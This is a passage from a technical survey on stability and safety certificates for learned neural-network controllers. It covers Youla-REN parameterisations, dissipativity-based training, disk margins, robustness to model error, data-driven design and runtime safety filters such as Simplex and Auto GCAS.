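where s is the input and σ the activation function. Because w appears on both sides, this is called an implicit layer. If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and a computer can calculate them in order. An ordinary deep network is of this type. With a general D the neurons depend on each other in circles, and the computer has to solve for all of them at once.

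Such an equation may have no solution, or several. With one neuron, w = ReLU(2w + 1) has no solution, while both w = 0 and w = 1 solve w = ReLU(2w − 1). If the coefficient of w is below 1, the equation always has exactly one solution. The contraction condition below includes a matrix version of this requirement.

To derive it, compare two runs of the network with the same inputs and let Δ stand for the difference between them. Every neuron satisfies the incremental constraint Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0 from the section on activation functions, where vᵢ is the neuron's input. The network contracts if some positive definite matrix P and positive multipliers λᵢ satisfy

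Δz⁺ᵀPΔz⁺ − ΔzᵀPΔz + 2 Σᵢ λᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for all Δz and Δw that are not both zero. The sum can't be negative, so the distance between the two runs, measured with P, must shrink at every step.

Checking this condition for a trained network requires solving an SDP. Enforcing it during training would require solving one repeatedly, which is slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues avoid the repeated solves by changing variables so that the condition becomes a requirement that a single matrix H be positive definite. The blocks of H are simple functions of the weights, P and the multipliers. Because XᵀX + εI is positive definite for any matrix X and any small ε > 0, the training program adjusts X, computes H = XᵀX + εI, and recovers the weights from the blocks of H.

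A REN with one state variable and no neurons shows how this works. It is the loop z(k+1) = az(k), and the construction gives

a = 2h₁₂ / (h₁₁ + h₂₂),

where the h's are the entries of H. Since H is positive definite, h₁₂² is less than h₁₁h₂₂, which is at most the square of (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2. So a lies between −1 and 1 for every X. If X has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) and ε is negligible, then h₁₁ = 13, h₂₂ = 26 and h₁₂ = 13, so a is about 0.67. Replacing the 1 with 100 changes a to about 0.06. No choice of the four numbers makes the loop unstable, so gradient descent needs no constraints.

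A similar construction can make the network passive or limit its Lipschitz constant. An engineer could then use the network in the composition proofs for dissipative components without analysing its weights. The REN family includes all stable linear systems, feedforward networks of any depth and several earlier types of contracting recurrent network. Barbara and colleagues also cite a proof that RENs can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz constant.

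Using a REN as Q gives a controller called a Youla-REN. If the plant is linear and the model of it is exact, the loop is stable for every choice of the REN's parameters. The guarantee therefore covers the network at every stage of training, including before it starts, and doesn't depend on the reward, the training data or how long training lasts.

### Nonlinear plants with hidden states

For their strongest results, Barbara and colleagues require the closed loop to be contracting and Lipschitz, which is a stronger condition than bounded behaviour. Here it means that a small change in the reference signals or disturbances over time causes only a proportionally small change in the response. A controller with these properties behaves predictably in conditions that did not occur in training.

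Given a suitable base controller and observer, a contracting and Lipschitz Q always preserves both properties if the plant is linear, even when the controller can't measure the whole state, or if the plant is nonlinear and the controller measures its state exactly. For a nonlinear plant with partial measurements, such a Q guarantees a weaker property, that the loop has a finite gain. In each case, the Youla form also covers every controller that achieves the guaranteed behavior.

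The strong properties can fail when the plant is nonlinear and the observer has to estimate its state. Barbara and colleagues prove this with an example that has one state variable. Without its reference signal, the plant is

x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + d(k),

and the observer runs x̂(k+1) = 0.5|x̂(k)| + u(k). The plant contracts without any help, so the base controller is zero. Q outputs 2.5 − 5s when this is negative and zero otherwise, where s = x − x̂. It has no memory and a Lipschitz constant of 5.

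When the disturbance is 2 at every step, the state settles at about −1.44 if the loop starts with x = 0 and x̂ = −1. If it starts with x = −1 and x̂ = 0, the state ends up cycling permanently through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. These two runs have the same disturbance but never converge to each other, so the loop is not contracting.

The cause is in the equation for the surprise,

s(k+1) = 0.5|x̂(k) + s(k)| − 0.5|x̂(k)| + d(k).

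The terms in x̂ remain here, although they would cancel in a linear plant. Since x̂ depends on the actions, Q influences its own input through these terms. The example is somewhat artificial because the sensor measures x exactly but the observer does not use the measurement. If the observer predicted each step from the measured state, the surprise would equal the disturbance and the loop would contract.

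However, Q's influence on its input is limited. The two absolute values differ by at most |s(k)|, so |s(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|s(k)| + |d(k)| whatever the action. With a disturbance of 2, the surprise eventually stays within about 4 of zero, which also bounds Q's output and the state. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two runs receive the same reference signals and disturbances, the distance between them at step k is at most

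cαᵏ + γD,

where α is below 1, c depends on the starting states, and D is the largest disturbance so far. They call this d-tube contraction, because each disturbed run ends up in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a width proportional to the disturbance. Without disturbances all runs converge. The response to known inputs, such as a reference path, also remains smooth, so it helps to measure or forecast as many disturbances as possible and pass them to the controller as known inputs.

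Barbara and colleagues also prove a converse for a common design in which the observer is a copy of the plant's model plus a correction, and the base controller acts on the observer's estimate. Every controller that makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz can be written in Youla form with a contracting and Lipschitz Q. The family therefore contains all the controllers with the strong property, along with some that have only the weaker one.

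### Limits on Q when the model is wrong

The surprises also depend on the actions when the model is inaccurate. Suppose the true plant in the first example has the factor 1.3 instead of 1.2. The surprise is then 0.1x(k) + d(k). Under the base controller, the gain from the learned action to the state is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the gain from the learned action to the surprise is 0.25. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if Q's gain is below 4. A Q that multiplies the surprise by 5 is stable on its own, but with this plant it makes the state grow by about 7 per cent per step.

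RENs are useful here because an engineer can set their Lipschitz constant in advance. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) compared several networks as Q in a linearised simulation of a cart balancing a pole whose unknown mass ranged from 0.2 to 2 kilograms. A REN with a suitable Lipschitz limit came within 0.55 per cent of the cost of an optimal controller given the mass. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, finished 7.72 per cent above that cost and had no stability guarantee. A plain recurrent network with ReLU neurons produced an unstable controller during training.

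Barbara and colleagues ran a similar test with partial measurements and pole masses from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. They compared the Youla-REN with a residual controller, which also adds a learned action to the base controller's, but computes it from the measurements instead of the surprises. A residual LSTM performed well over the length of a training run, but became unstable when the pole was light and the test was several times longer. The Youla-REN remained stable and close to optimal for every mass in the range.

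A residual REN performed much worse when its gain was limited enough to guarantee stability. The learned action affects the measurements, which the residual REN takes as input, much more than it affects the prediction errors that the Youla version uses. The small-gain theorem therefore limits the residual REN's gain much more tightly. After accounting for the filters around the networks, the Youla version could have more than 200 times the gain of the residual version.

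Training runs of only 100 seconds caused similar trouble in a linear problem with two state variables, whose optimal controller is close to instability. Some residual controllers appeared stable for that long but diverged in longer tests, while the Youla-RENs did well throughout.

In a nonlinear system with three state variables, the objective penalised only control effort. Doing nothing would have minimised it but let the system diverge. The Youla-REN reduced the objective while keeping the loop stable. All the experiments were simulations, and the comparisons with other learned controllers used linear plants, for which the theory is strongest.

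### Training without a base controller

Unlike the Youla approach, the method in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) does not start from a controller that already works. It requires the closed loop to be dissipative with respect to a supply rate that the engineer chooses, which can express stability, passivity or a limit on the gain from disturbances to errors. As in the theorems of Yin and colleagues, quadratic constraints describe the neurons and the uncertain parts of the plant.

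The training program alternates between two steps. A reinforcement-learning step changes the controller to increase the reward, and an SDP then looks for a storage function that proves the new controller dissipative. If it finds none, the program searches for a controller and a storage function together. This problem is not convex, because the two multiply each other in the inequality, but a change of variables makes it convex. The program then uses the resulting storage function to find the certified controller closest to the one from the reinforcement-learning step.

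In the first experiment, the controller balanced a pendulum and could measure only its angle. The reward penalised only torque. Networks without the constraint learned to apply no torque, so the pendulum fell. The dissipative network had 16 neurons and incurred about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller that Junnarkar and colleagues trained with the same stability guarantee. It took longer to bring the pendulum upright, but the reward didn't penalise delay.

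The second experiment used a cart with a flexible rod fixed on top. The proof used a simpler model with a rigid rod and an error term large enough to include the flexible one. For both the neural and the linear controller, the gain from a force disturbance to the rigid model's state was guaranteed to be at most 0.99. In a simulation from the same starting position, the neural controller stabilised the cart with less effort than the linear one.

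These results show that a nonlinear controller can perform better than a linear one while keeping the guarantee. But the theorems apply to controllers that act continuously, and Junnarkar and colleagues note that they do not strictly cover the simulations, which proceed in small time steps. The computation for one correction also grows with the sixth power of the combined number of plant states and neurons, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by about 64. Training became less reliable with more neurons. On the pendulum, the average penalty rose from 5 per cent of the maximum with 16 neurons to 27 per cent with 32.

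Adding a penalty for violating the inequality avoids solving the SDPs during training. On the pendulum, this method performed about as well early on and was steadier later, but a penalty alone doesn't guarantee stability.

### Learning the supply rate

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, let the training program choose the supply rate as well. It learns a storage function V for the plant, together with matrices Q, S and R that may vary with the state. This Q is unrelated to the Youla parameter. The supply rate is

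xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu.

For a given state, the action u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx minimises this expression, giving −xᵀ(SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q)x. If SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q is positive definite, the supply is negative everywhere except at zero. Since the plant is dissipative, V then falls and the loop converges. The same controller stabilises any other plant that is dissipative with the same V and supply rate.

For example, the unstable plant ẋ = x + u with V = x²/2 is dissipative for Q = 3.25, S = 2 and R = 1, because the supply minus the rate of change of V is 2.25x² + 3xu + u² = (1.5x + u)², which is never negative. The formula gives u = −2x, so the loop becomes ẋ = −x.

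Only part of this guarantee is built in. The formula for u ensures stability if the learned functions satisfy the dissipation inequality and the matrices meet their conditions, and the solver dReal still has to check both throughout the region after training. The benefit is better performance. Wang and colleagues prove that the controller is optimal for a certain cost function and train the learned functions so that this cost resembles the one the engineer wants.

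The table gives average costs over 30 simulated runs. The neural Lyapunov method from the previous section does not account for cost, and the unconstrained method minimises it along sample trajectories.

| System | Neural Lyapunov | Learned dissipativity | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, controller without memory | 119.7 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Pendulum, controller with memory | 125.7 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
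| Flexible rod on a cart | 3191.2 | 361.3 | 284.0 |

The learned dissipative controllers performed much better than the neural Lyapunov controllers, and came close to the unconstrained ones on the pendulum. On a linear circuit, the method reproduced the known optimal controller, with a cost of 19.5. The unconstrained controller had a lower cost of 15.0 on the test runs but failed to stabilise the circuit.

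### What the guarantee costs

All of these methods need equations for the plant, or at least a model with a bound on its error. A Youla controller also needs a stabilising base controller and a good observer, which for a complex robot may be harder to build than the network. Barbara and colleagues leave two problems for future work: building contracting observers for complex systems and finding tight bounds on the gain from the learned action to the surprises. If the gain bound is loose, the limit on Q has to be stricter than necessary, and the controller performs worse.

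Computing the implicit layer at every step can be slow for a large REN. The construction from XᵀX + εI also produces dense matrices, which makes it hard to include sparse structures such as the convolutions in image-processing networks. A controller that works from camera images would therefore need another family of stable networks or a separate network to process the images.

A stable family can also contain very bad controllers. In the first example, with an exact model, Q can multiply every surprise by 1,000. The loop is still stable, and the state returns to zero once the disturbances stop. But a lasting disturbance of 0.05 pushes the state to about 100, compared with 0.1 under the base controller alone. If the reward favoured large deviations, training could produce this controller without leaving the stable family.

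## Does the certificate survive a wrong model of the controlled system?

The equations behind a certificate never match a machine exactly. Motors weaken with age, and a robot arm moves differently once it holds a load. In the previous section, a learned component that multiplied every surprise by 5 was harmless when the plant's factor was 1.2 but destabilised the loop when it was 1.3. Control engineers therefore also measure the stability margin, which is how far the plant can depart from its model before the loop becomes unstable.

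### Gain, phase, and both at once

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −0.7x. If the actuator delivers g times the commanded action, the loop is x(k+1) = (1.2 − 0.7g)x(k), which converges for g between about 0.29 and 3.14. This range is the gain margin.

The phase margin is the extra lag at which the loop's oscillations stop dying out. Lag is how much later a sine wave comes out of the plant and controller than it went in, measured as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example that tolerates any gain factor below 3.6, or an extra lag of up to 29.1 degrees. At the frequency where that lag limit applies, this is a delay of about 0.29 seconds.

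Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. Doubling the gain in this example reduces the tolerable lag to 11.5 degrees, so a doubled gain and a lag of 12 degrees together make the loop unstable, although each is well within its margin. Seiler and colleagues also construct a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1 that a small combined change can destabilise. Such loops were rare when engineers designed controllers by hand, because those controllers had few adjustable parameters. An optimiser with many parameters can improve both classical margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined changes, which is a reason for caution with neural networks.

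The disk margin covers combined changes. It multiplies the loop's response by a complex number f, whose size is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. In the symmetric version,

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), where δ is any complex number with |δ| < α.

These values of f fill a disk around 1. The disk margin is the largest α at which the loop is stable for every f in the disk. In the example above, it is about 0.46, so the gain can change by a factor of up to 1.59, the phase can change by up to 26 degrees, or both can change together as long as f stays in the disk.

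The margin a loop needs depends on how fast it acts. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model used for control design. The model is accurate at low frequencies, but at higher frequencies the drives differ from it in both gain and phase. A standard requirement such as 45 degrees of phase margin is adequate only if the model is still accurate at the loop's critical frequencies.

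### Doyle's optimal controllers without a margin

In the 1970s, control theorists proved that an optimal linear regulator that measures the full state has generous stability margins. With one actuator and a standard quadratic cost, it tolerates any gain factor above one half and phase errors of up to 60 degrees. When part of the state is hidden, engineers add a Kalman filter, the optimal observer for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. The combination is the optimal controller for noisy, partial measurements, but it does not keep the regulator's guaranteed margins.

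John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) has a three-word abstract: "There are none." Apart from noise, his counterexample is the plant

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu,

with a sensor that measures only x₁. The designer assumes m = 1. The optimal regulator is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), and the Kalman filter corrects both of its estimates by d times the prediction error. The designer's cost weights determine f, and the assumed noise levels determine d.

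With f = 10 and exact knowledge of the state, the loop converges for every m above 0.2. When the regulator uses the filter's estimates instead, stability requires every coefficient of a certain polynomial to be positive. Two of them are

1 + (1 − m)fd and f + d − 4 − 2(1 − m)fd.

For f = d = 10, the first is positive only if m is below 1.01, and the second only if m is above 0.92. An actuator more than 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes therefore destabilises the optimal loop. Larger values of f and d push both limits towards 1, so no margin, however small, holds for all such controllers.

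The filter causes the problem because it predicts the effect of each action using a copy of the model, with m = 1. When the real effect differs, the estimate is wrong and the regulator reacts strongly to the error. Doyle's result is also relevant to controllers trained by reinforcement learning on a single simulator. Such training optimises the controller for one model, and a controller can be exactly optimal for that model yet have almost no margin.

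### Adaptive controllers and the dynamics left out of the model

Adaptive controllers keep learning during operation by adjusting their own gains, which might correct for a wrong model. By 1980 theorists had proved several of them stable, assuming that the designer knew a bound on the number of the plant's state variables. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein tested what happens when this assumption does not hold.

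Their design model is ẏ = −y + 2u. The controller applies u = θr − ky, where r is the reference signal, and tries to make y follow a desired response yₘ. With the error e = y − yₘ, it adjusts its two gains by

θ̇ = −γer and k̇ = γey,

where γ is a positive constant. In the design model every positive k gives a stable loop, so k can't become too large. The simulated plant also contained a fast, well-damped component that reacts within a fraction of a second. With that component, the loop is unstable for k above about 17.

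A persistent disturbance can push k past this limit. Suppose r is constant and a small sine wave disturbs the measured output. The desired response yₘ is then constant too, and the gain θ stops drifting only when the average error is zero. At that point the average of ey = e(e + yₘ) equals the average of e², which is positive as long as the disturbance lasts. The gain k therefore keeps rising, and the loop may appear stable for a long time before it becomes unstable. In the simulations, a reference signal with a sine wave near the critical frequency also destabilised the loop.

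Later designs limit the gains to a fixed range or stop adapting when the error is small. The same concern applies to any controller that keeps training after deployment. If its stability proof relies on a model without fast dynamics, training can move the controller into a region where those dynamics matter.

### Disk margins for neural controllers

Gain and phase describe how a linear system responds to sine waves, so they don't apply directly to a loop with a neural network in it. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) therefore replaces the complex number δ with an unknown component at the plant's input. This component may be nonlinear, change over time and have memory, as long as its gain is below α. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes the component, and sector bounds describe the neurons. An SDP can then search for one Lyapunov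 function that covers all these cases. Solving the SDP for different values of α gives the largest margin the method can certify. Training alternates between reinforcement learning and a corrective SDP, as in the same group's dissipativity method.

The experiment again used a cart with a flexible rod and measured only the position of the rod's tip. The required margin was α = 0.353, which allows a gain factor of up to 1.43 (3 decibels) or a phase error of up to 20 degrees. Averaged over three training runs per controller, the neural controller with this margin earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a maximum of 4,000, and a linear controller with the same margin earned about 1,500. Two neural controllers without a margin requirement earned about 3,000, so the requirement reduced the neural controller's reward by about a quarter.

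Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margin for a simpler model with a rigid rod, but trained and tested the controllers on a model with a flexible rod. If the rod is as stiff as steel, the flexible model at its resonant frequency responds about 30 times as strongly as the rigid one, which is far outside a disk that allows a factor of 1.43. The controller worked in simulation, but the certificate doesn't prove that it stabilises the flexible rod. A proof would need an uncertainty description that grows with frequency.

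### Training against the worst permitted plant

SDP methods replace both the known and the unknown parts of a loop with quadratic constraints (QCs). The known parts don't need this, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can bound sin θ or a neural network directly. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) therefore uses QCs only for the uncertainty.

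Suppose an actuator adds an unknown error w to the command v, with |w| ≤ 0.25|v|. We can write w = 0.25sv, with s between −1 and 1, so that the verifier can treat s as one more variable to split. Junnarkar and colleagues require that, for every such s and every disturbance within a bound, the state stays in the certified region and the storage function satisfies the dissipation inequality.

Training uses a gradient search and a growing box, as in the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, but it searches over disturbances and actuator errors as well as states. α,β-CROWN checks the final result.

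The test plant was a pendulum whose motor could barely hold it horizontal. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed. In the middle column, the certificate bounds the gain from a disturbance torque to the state. In the right-hand column, it proves stability with the 25 per cent actuator error.

| Method | Area with gain bound | Area with actuator error |
|---|---|---|
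| SDP with QCs for everything | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Same controller and storage function, checked by α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement came from analysing the known parts exactly. In the first experiment, this made the area 51 times larger before training, and training then increased it by about another 50%. The SDP took two seconds, compared with 32 and 115 minutes for the full method.

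However, the constraint on the actuator error must hold at every instant, so it excludes an actuator that lags. The fast component that destabilised the adaptive controllers lags in this way. Junnarkar and colleagues leave IQCs, which can describe such lags, to future work. Their proof is also for a pendulum model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, which adds another model error because a real pendulum moves continuously.

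### When the model is learned from data

If nobody has equations for the plant, engineers can fit a model to measurements. A certificate then needs a bound on the model's error, and the type of bound depends on the learning method. The table summarizes a comparison by Schoellig and colleagues.

| What is learned | Bound on the error | What the bound assumes | Guarantee it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
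| Linear model, by regression | A range for each coefficient or an ellipsoid for all of them | The plant is linear, at least near the operating point | Robust stability, and constraints that hold always or with a stated probability |
| Gaussian process | A standard deviation at every state | The prior and the noise model are right | Constraints with a stated probability, and stability under further assumptions |
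| Neural network | A worst-case bound from smoothness, or an estimate of uncertainty | Known limits on how fast the functions change | Stability from Lipschitz or sector bounds, ISS for some recurrent models |
| Policy, by model-free reinforcement learning | None | – | None intrinsic |

Linear regression fits most easily into the earlier theorems. If the estimate of the plant's factor is 1.2 and the error is at most 0.1, the true factor is between 1.1 and 1.3. The controller u = −0.7x then gives a loop factor between 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop is stable for every plant consistent with the estimate. One can also treat the error as a disturbance. It changes the next state by at most 1 while |x| ≤ 10, so the ISS bound applies as long as the controller keeps the state in that range. Learning some linear plants to a given accuracy takes exponentially many samples in the worst case.

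A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two states are related. The fitted model gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every state, and the standard deviation is usually larger far from the data.

Schoellig and colleagues show how much this depends on the kernel. They learn the height of wavy terrain from noisy measurements with a gap in the middle. Bayesian linear regression, a simpler method, fits a weighted sum of chosen functions. It predicts the terrain in the gap well if those functions have the right wavelength. A well-tuned Gaussian process doesn't require the wavelength in advance, but its uncertainty in the gap is larger. With the wrong functions or kernel settings, both methods can give a wrong prediction with a narrow error band. A controller that relies on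 the band would then not be cautious enough where the model is wrong.

In a second example, a car drives over this terrain with a speed limit of 0.6. Its controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with the learned model, applies the first action and then plans again. To allow for model error, the controller keeps the predicted speed β standard deviations below the limit. The car broke the limit with β = 0. Raising β to 2 made the violations subside but worsened performance on the driving objective. Adding measurements from the gap improved performance again without violations.

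A probability attached to such a plan is often approximate. The Gaussian process predicts one step, so the planner has to feed uncertain predictions back into it to predict further ahead. Common methods approximate the result with a normal distribution and may ignore the correlation between successive errors. Worst-case sets avoid these approximations but often make the controller too cautious.

A small average error on test data does not bound a neural network model's error at the states between the test points. Lipschitz constants can provide such a bound. If the plant has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the network has one of 3, their difference can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the error is at most 0.05 at any state within 0.01 of a perfectly fitted sample. But samples give only a lower bound on the plant's constant, so the upper bound of 2 has to come from physical knowledge.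 Similarly, a proof that a recurrent model is input-to-state stable (ISS) applies only to the model, and the difference between the plant and the model still needs a bound.

Model-free reinforcement learning has no model error to bound because it learns a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the plant. Its controllers may still be stable. Several certified controllers in earlier sections came from reinforcement learning, but their guarantees came from separate proofs that used equations for the plant.

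### Designing the controller directly from data

Some methods compute a controller directly from measurements, without fitting a model first. Suppose we have two measurements of a plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k), where a and b are unknown. From state 1, the action 0 led to state 1.2. From state 1.2, the action −1 led to state 0.44. Multiplying the first measurement by −0.44 and the second by 1.2, then adding them, gives a starting state of 1, an action of −1.2 and a next state of 0. Because the plant is linear, the action −1.2 must take the state from 1 to 0, so u = −1.2x stabilises the plant. This calculation doesn't require finding a or b.

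Schoellig and colleagues describe the general version, which rests on Willems' fundamental lemma. For a controllable linear plant, one sufficiently varied recording is enough to construct every possible trajectory of a given length. An SDP can then search for a combination of measurements that yields a stabilising controller and a Lyapunov function. The measured states and actions must vary independently. If both actions above had been zero, the data would have contained no information about b.

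When the data are noisy, many plants are consistent with them. Robust versions of data-driven methods stabilise all of these plants, given a bound on the noise. For nonlinear plants, data-driven methods often need a list of functions that can express the plant's equations.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) make the same assumption but identify the model first. They assume that ẋ = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as x₁x₂, and the matrix A is unknown. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, linear algebra recovers A without error. They then train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function on the identified model, and use dReal to verify them outside a small ball around the equilibrium. A separate argument covers the inside of the ball.

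In simulation, 300 samples were enough to certify a controller for the chaotic Lorenz system, and 50 for a magnet that levitates an iron ball. For noisy measurements, Hu and colleagues prove a stricter condition that makes V fall for every matrix A consistent with the data and the noise bound. It adds two penalties to the usual inequality, one based on the noise bound and one on how well the data determine A. But these conditions cover errors in the coefficients, not functions missing from the list. If the list leaves out friction, more samples will not make the certificate valid for the real machine.

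### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A 95 per cent confidence level on a regression's error bound means that the bound would hold for at least 95 per cent of the datasets that might have been collected. Once the data are collected, either the plant is within the bound and the certificate holds on every run, or the plant is outside the bound and the loop may fail on every run. Robots that share one learned model would also share its error, so the error wouldn't average out across a fleet of a hundred.

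Chance can also enter during each run. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, define the p-region of attraction as the set of starting states from which a random loop converges with probability at least p. They train a neural Lyapunov function with a stochastic version of Zubov's theorem and use dReal to check that V falls on average wherever V < c, except at the equilibrium. The probability that the loop stays in this region and converges is then at least

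1 − V(x(0))/c.

The average of V cannot rise, and V reaches c on any run that leaves the region, so the probability of leaving is at most V(x(0))/c.

A discrete-time example shows how conservative the bound can be. Suppose the state x halves with probability 0.9 and doubles with probability 0.1 at each step. The function V = x² is then multiplied on average by 0.9 · 0.25 + 0.1 · 4 = 0.625 per step. Suppose also that the model is valid only for |x| < 1, so c = 1. If the state starts at 0.3, the bound on the probability that it ever leaves this range is 0.3² = 0.09. The true probability is 1/81, or about 0.012.

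Su and colleagues require the noise model to be known and the noise to vanish at the equilibrium. This assumption fits a plant with a randomly varying gain, but not a drone in constant gusts. A linear loop with steady Gaussian noise eventually leaves every bounded region, so a guarantee that it stays inside one has to specify a time limit.

Distribution shift means the data or noise in operation differ from those on which the certificate is based. If the chance of doubling in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the state leaves the range with probability 1/9, or about 11 per cent, which exceeds the certified 9 per cent. V now rises on average, which violates the theorem's assumption. Deploying a controller can cause such a shift, as it did for the copied expert. Schoellig and colleagues mention event-triggered learning, which updates the model when a test indicates that it is no longer accurate,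 but the updated model needs a new certificate.

Cameras make the assumptions harder to justify. Yang and colleagues could certify a loop with lidar because a formula gives the length of each ray from the drone's position. No comparable formula gives every pixel of a camera image under all lighting and weather. Engineers usually have a network estimate the state from the image and treat the estimation error e as a disturbance. With u = −0.7(x + e), the first example becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k). If |e| never exceeds 0.05, the state ends up within 0.07 of zero.

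Tests on images can't establish that large errors never occur. They may show that such errors occur in fewer than one image in a thousand, but at 30 images per second that still allows one about every 33 seconds. The errors are also not independent, because low sun can spoil a hundred images in a row. Conformal prediction can turn test results into an error bound that holds with a stated probability. In its standard form, it assumes that new images are statistically interchangeable with the test images, and this assumption fails when the weather changes.

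The classical margins are useful here too, because a network that overestimates every distance by the same factor acts as a gain error, and its image-processing time adds lag. In the first example, the loop remains stable when the network overestimates by a factor of 3, with x(k+1) = −0.9x(k), but diverges at a factor of 3.2.

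## Can a runtime filter keep an uncertified controller safe?

The proof methods described so far may all fail for a controller that works from camera images. Engineers can leave such a controller uncertified and instead certify a safety filter, a smaller component that checks each proposed action and changes it only when it would break a safety condition.

The uncertified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a steep turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Its designers did not need a model of the pilot. A proof about a filter likewise needs no model of the network behind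 it, so it stays valid when engineers retrain or replace that network.

### Barrier functions

Let h be a function of the state, and let the safe set contain all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The engineer chooses h so that this set contains no forbidden state. Then h is a barrier function if, for some α above 0 and at most 1, every state x in the safe set and its next state x⁺ satisfy

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x).

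Neither factor on the right is negative, so h(x⁺) ≥ 0 and the next state is also in the safe set. The condition therefore applies again, and after k steps

h(x(k)) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏ h(x(0)) ≥ 0.

This makes the safe set invariant. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h may rise, and it may fall by at most a fraction α of its value in one step.

Suppose a robot is d = 10 metres from a wall, and each second a command u moves it u metres closer, so d⁺ = d − u. With h = d and α = 0.2, the condition is d − u ≥ 0.8d, or u ≤ 0.2d. The robot may move at most 2 metres in the first second, so the filter cuts a command of 3 to 2 but leaves a command of 1.5 unchanged. At 8 metres the limit is 1.6, and after ten steps at the limit the robot is about 1.07 metres from the wall. With α = 1 it could reach the wall in one step.

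### Three ways to build a filter

At every step, a barrier-function filter picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the barrier condition and the actuator limits. In continuous time, if the plant's velocity depends linearly on the action, this optimisation problem is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly. The engineer must prove beforehand that every state in the safe set has at least one such action. The hardest step is usually finding a suitable barrier function h. Schoellig and colleagues note that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the largest possible safe set on a grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

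A predictive filter needs only a small safe set, called the terminal set. For a car, this set might contain only states where the car is stationary and clear of obstacles. The engineer must first prove that some simple controller keeps the plant in the terminal set. At each step, the filter looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, and which satisfies all constraints and ends in the terminal set. If a plan exists now, one also exists at the next step, because the filter can drop the action just taken and add one action of the simple controller at the end. The search adds computation during operation, especially for nonlinear plants.

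The Simplex architecture switches between the uncertified controller and a trusted backup. A decision module predicts the next state under the proposed action and uses the backup's action instead if that state lies outside the safe set. The engineer must already have proved that the backup keeps the safe set invariant. The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point for learned controllers.

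Auto GCAS is a Simplex design that simulates its recovery manoeuvre instead of storing a safe set. It acts when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, since one pilot said a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. They measured when pilots themselves would pull up and aimed for recoveries that start less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

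*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof about the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is sound because, if a newly proposed escape path fails the check, the system can still follow the last one that passed.

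Simplex designs also need a rule for returning control. In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural controller and retrains it during operation, using the cases where it proposed an unsafe action. Returning control too early can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. For systems with several components, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from an assume-guarantee contract.

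### A test on a ground robot

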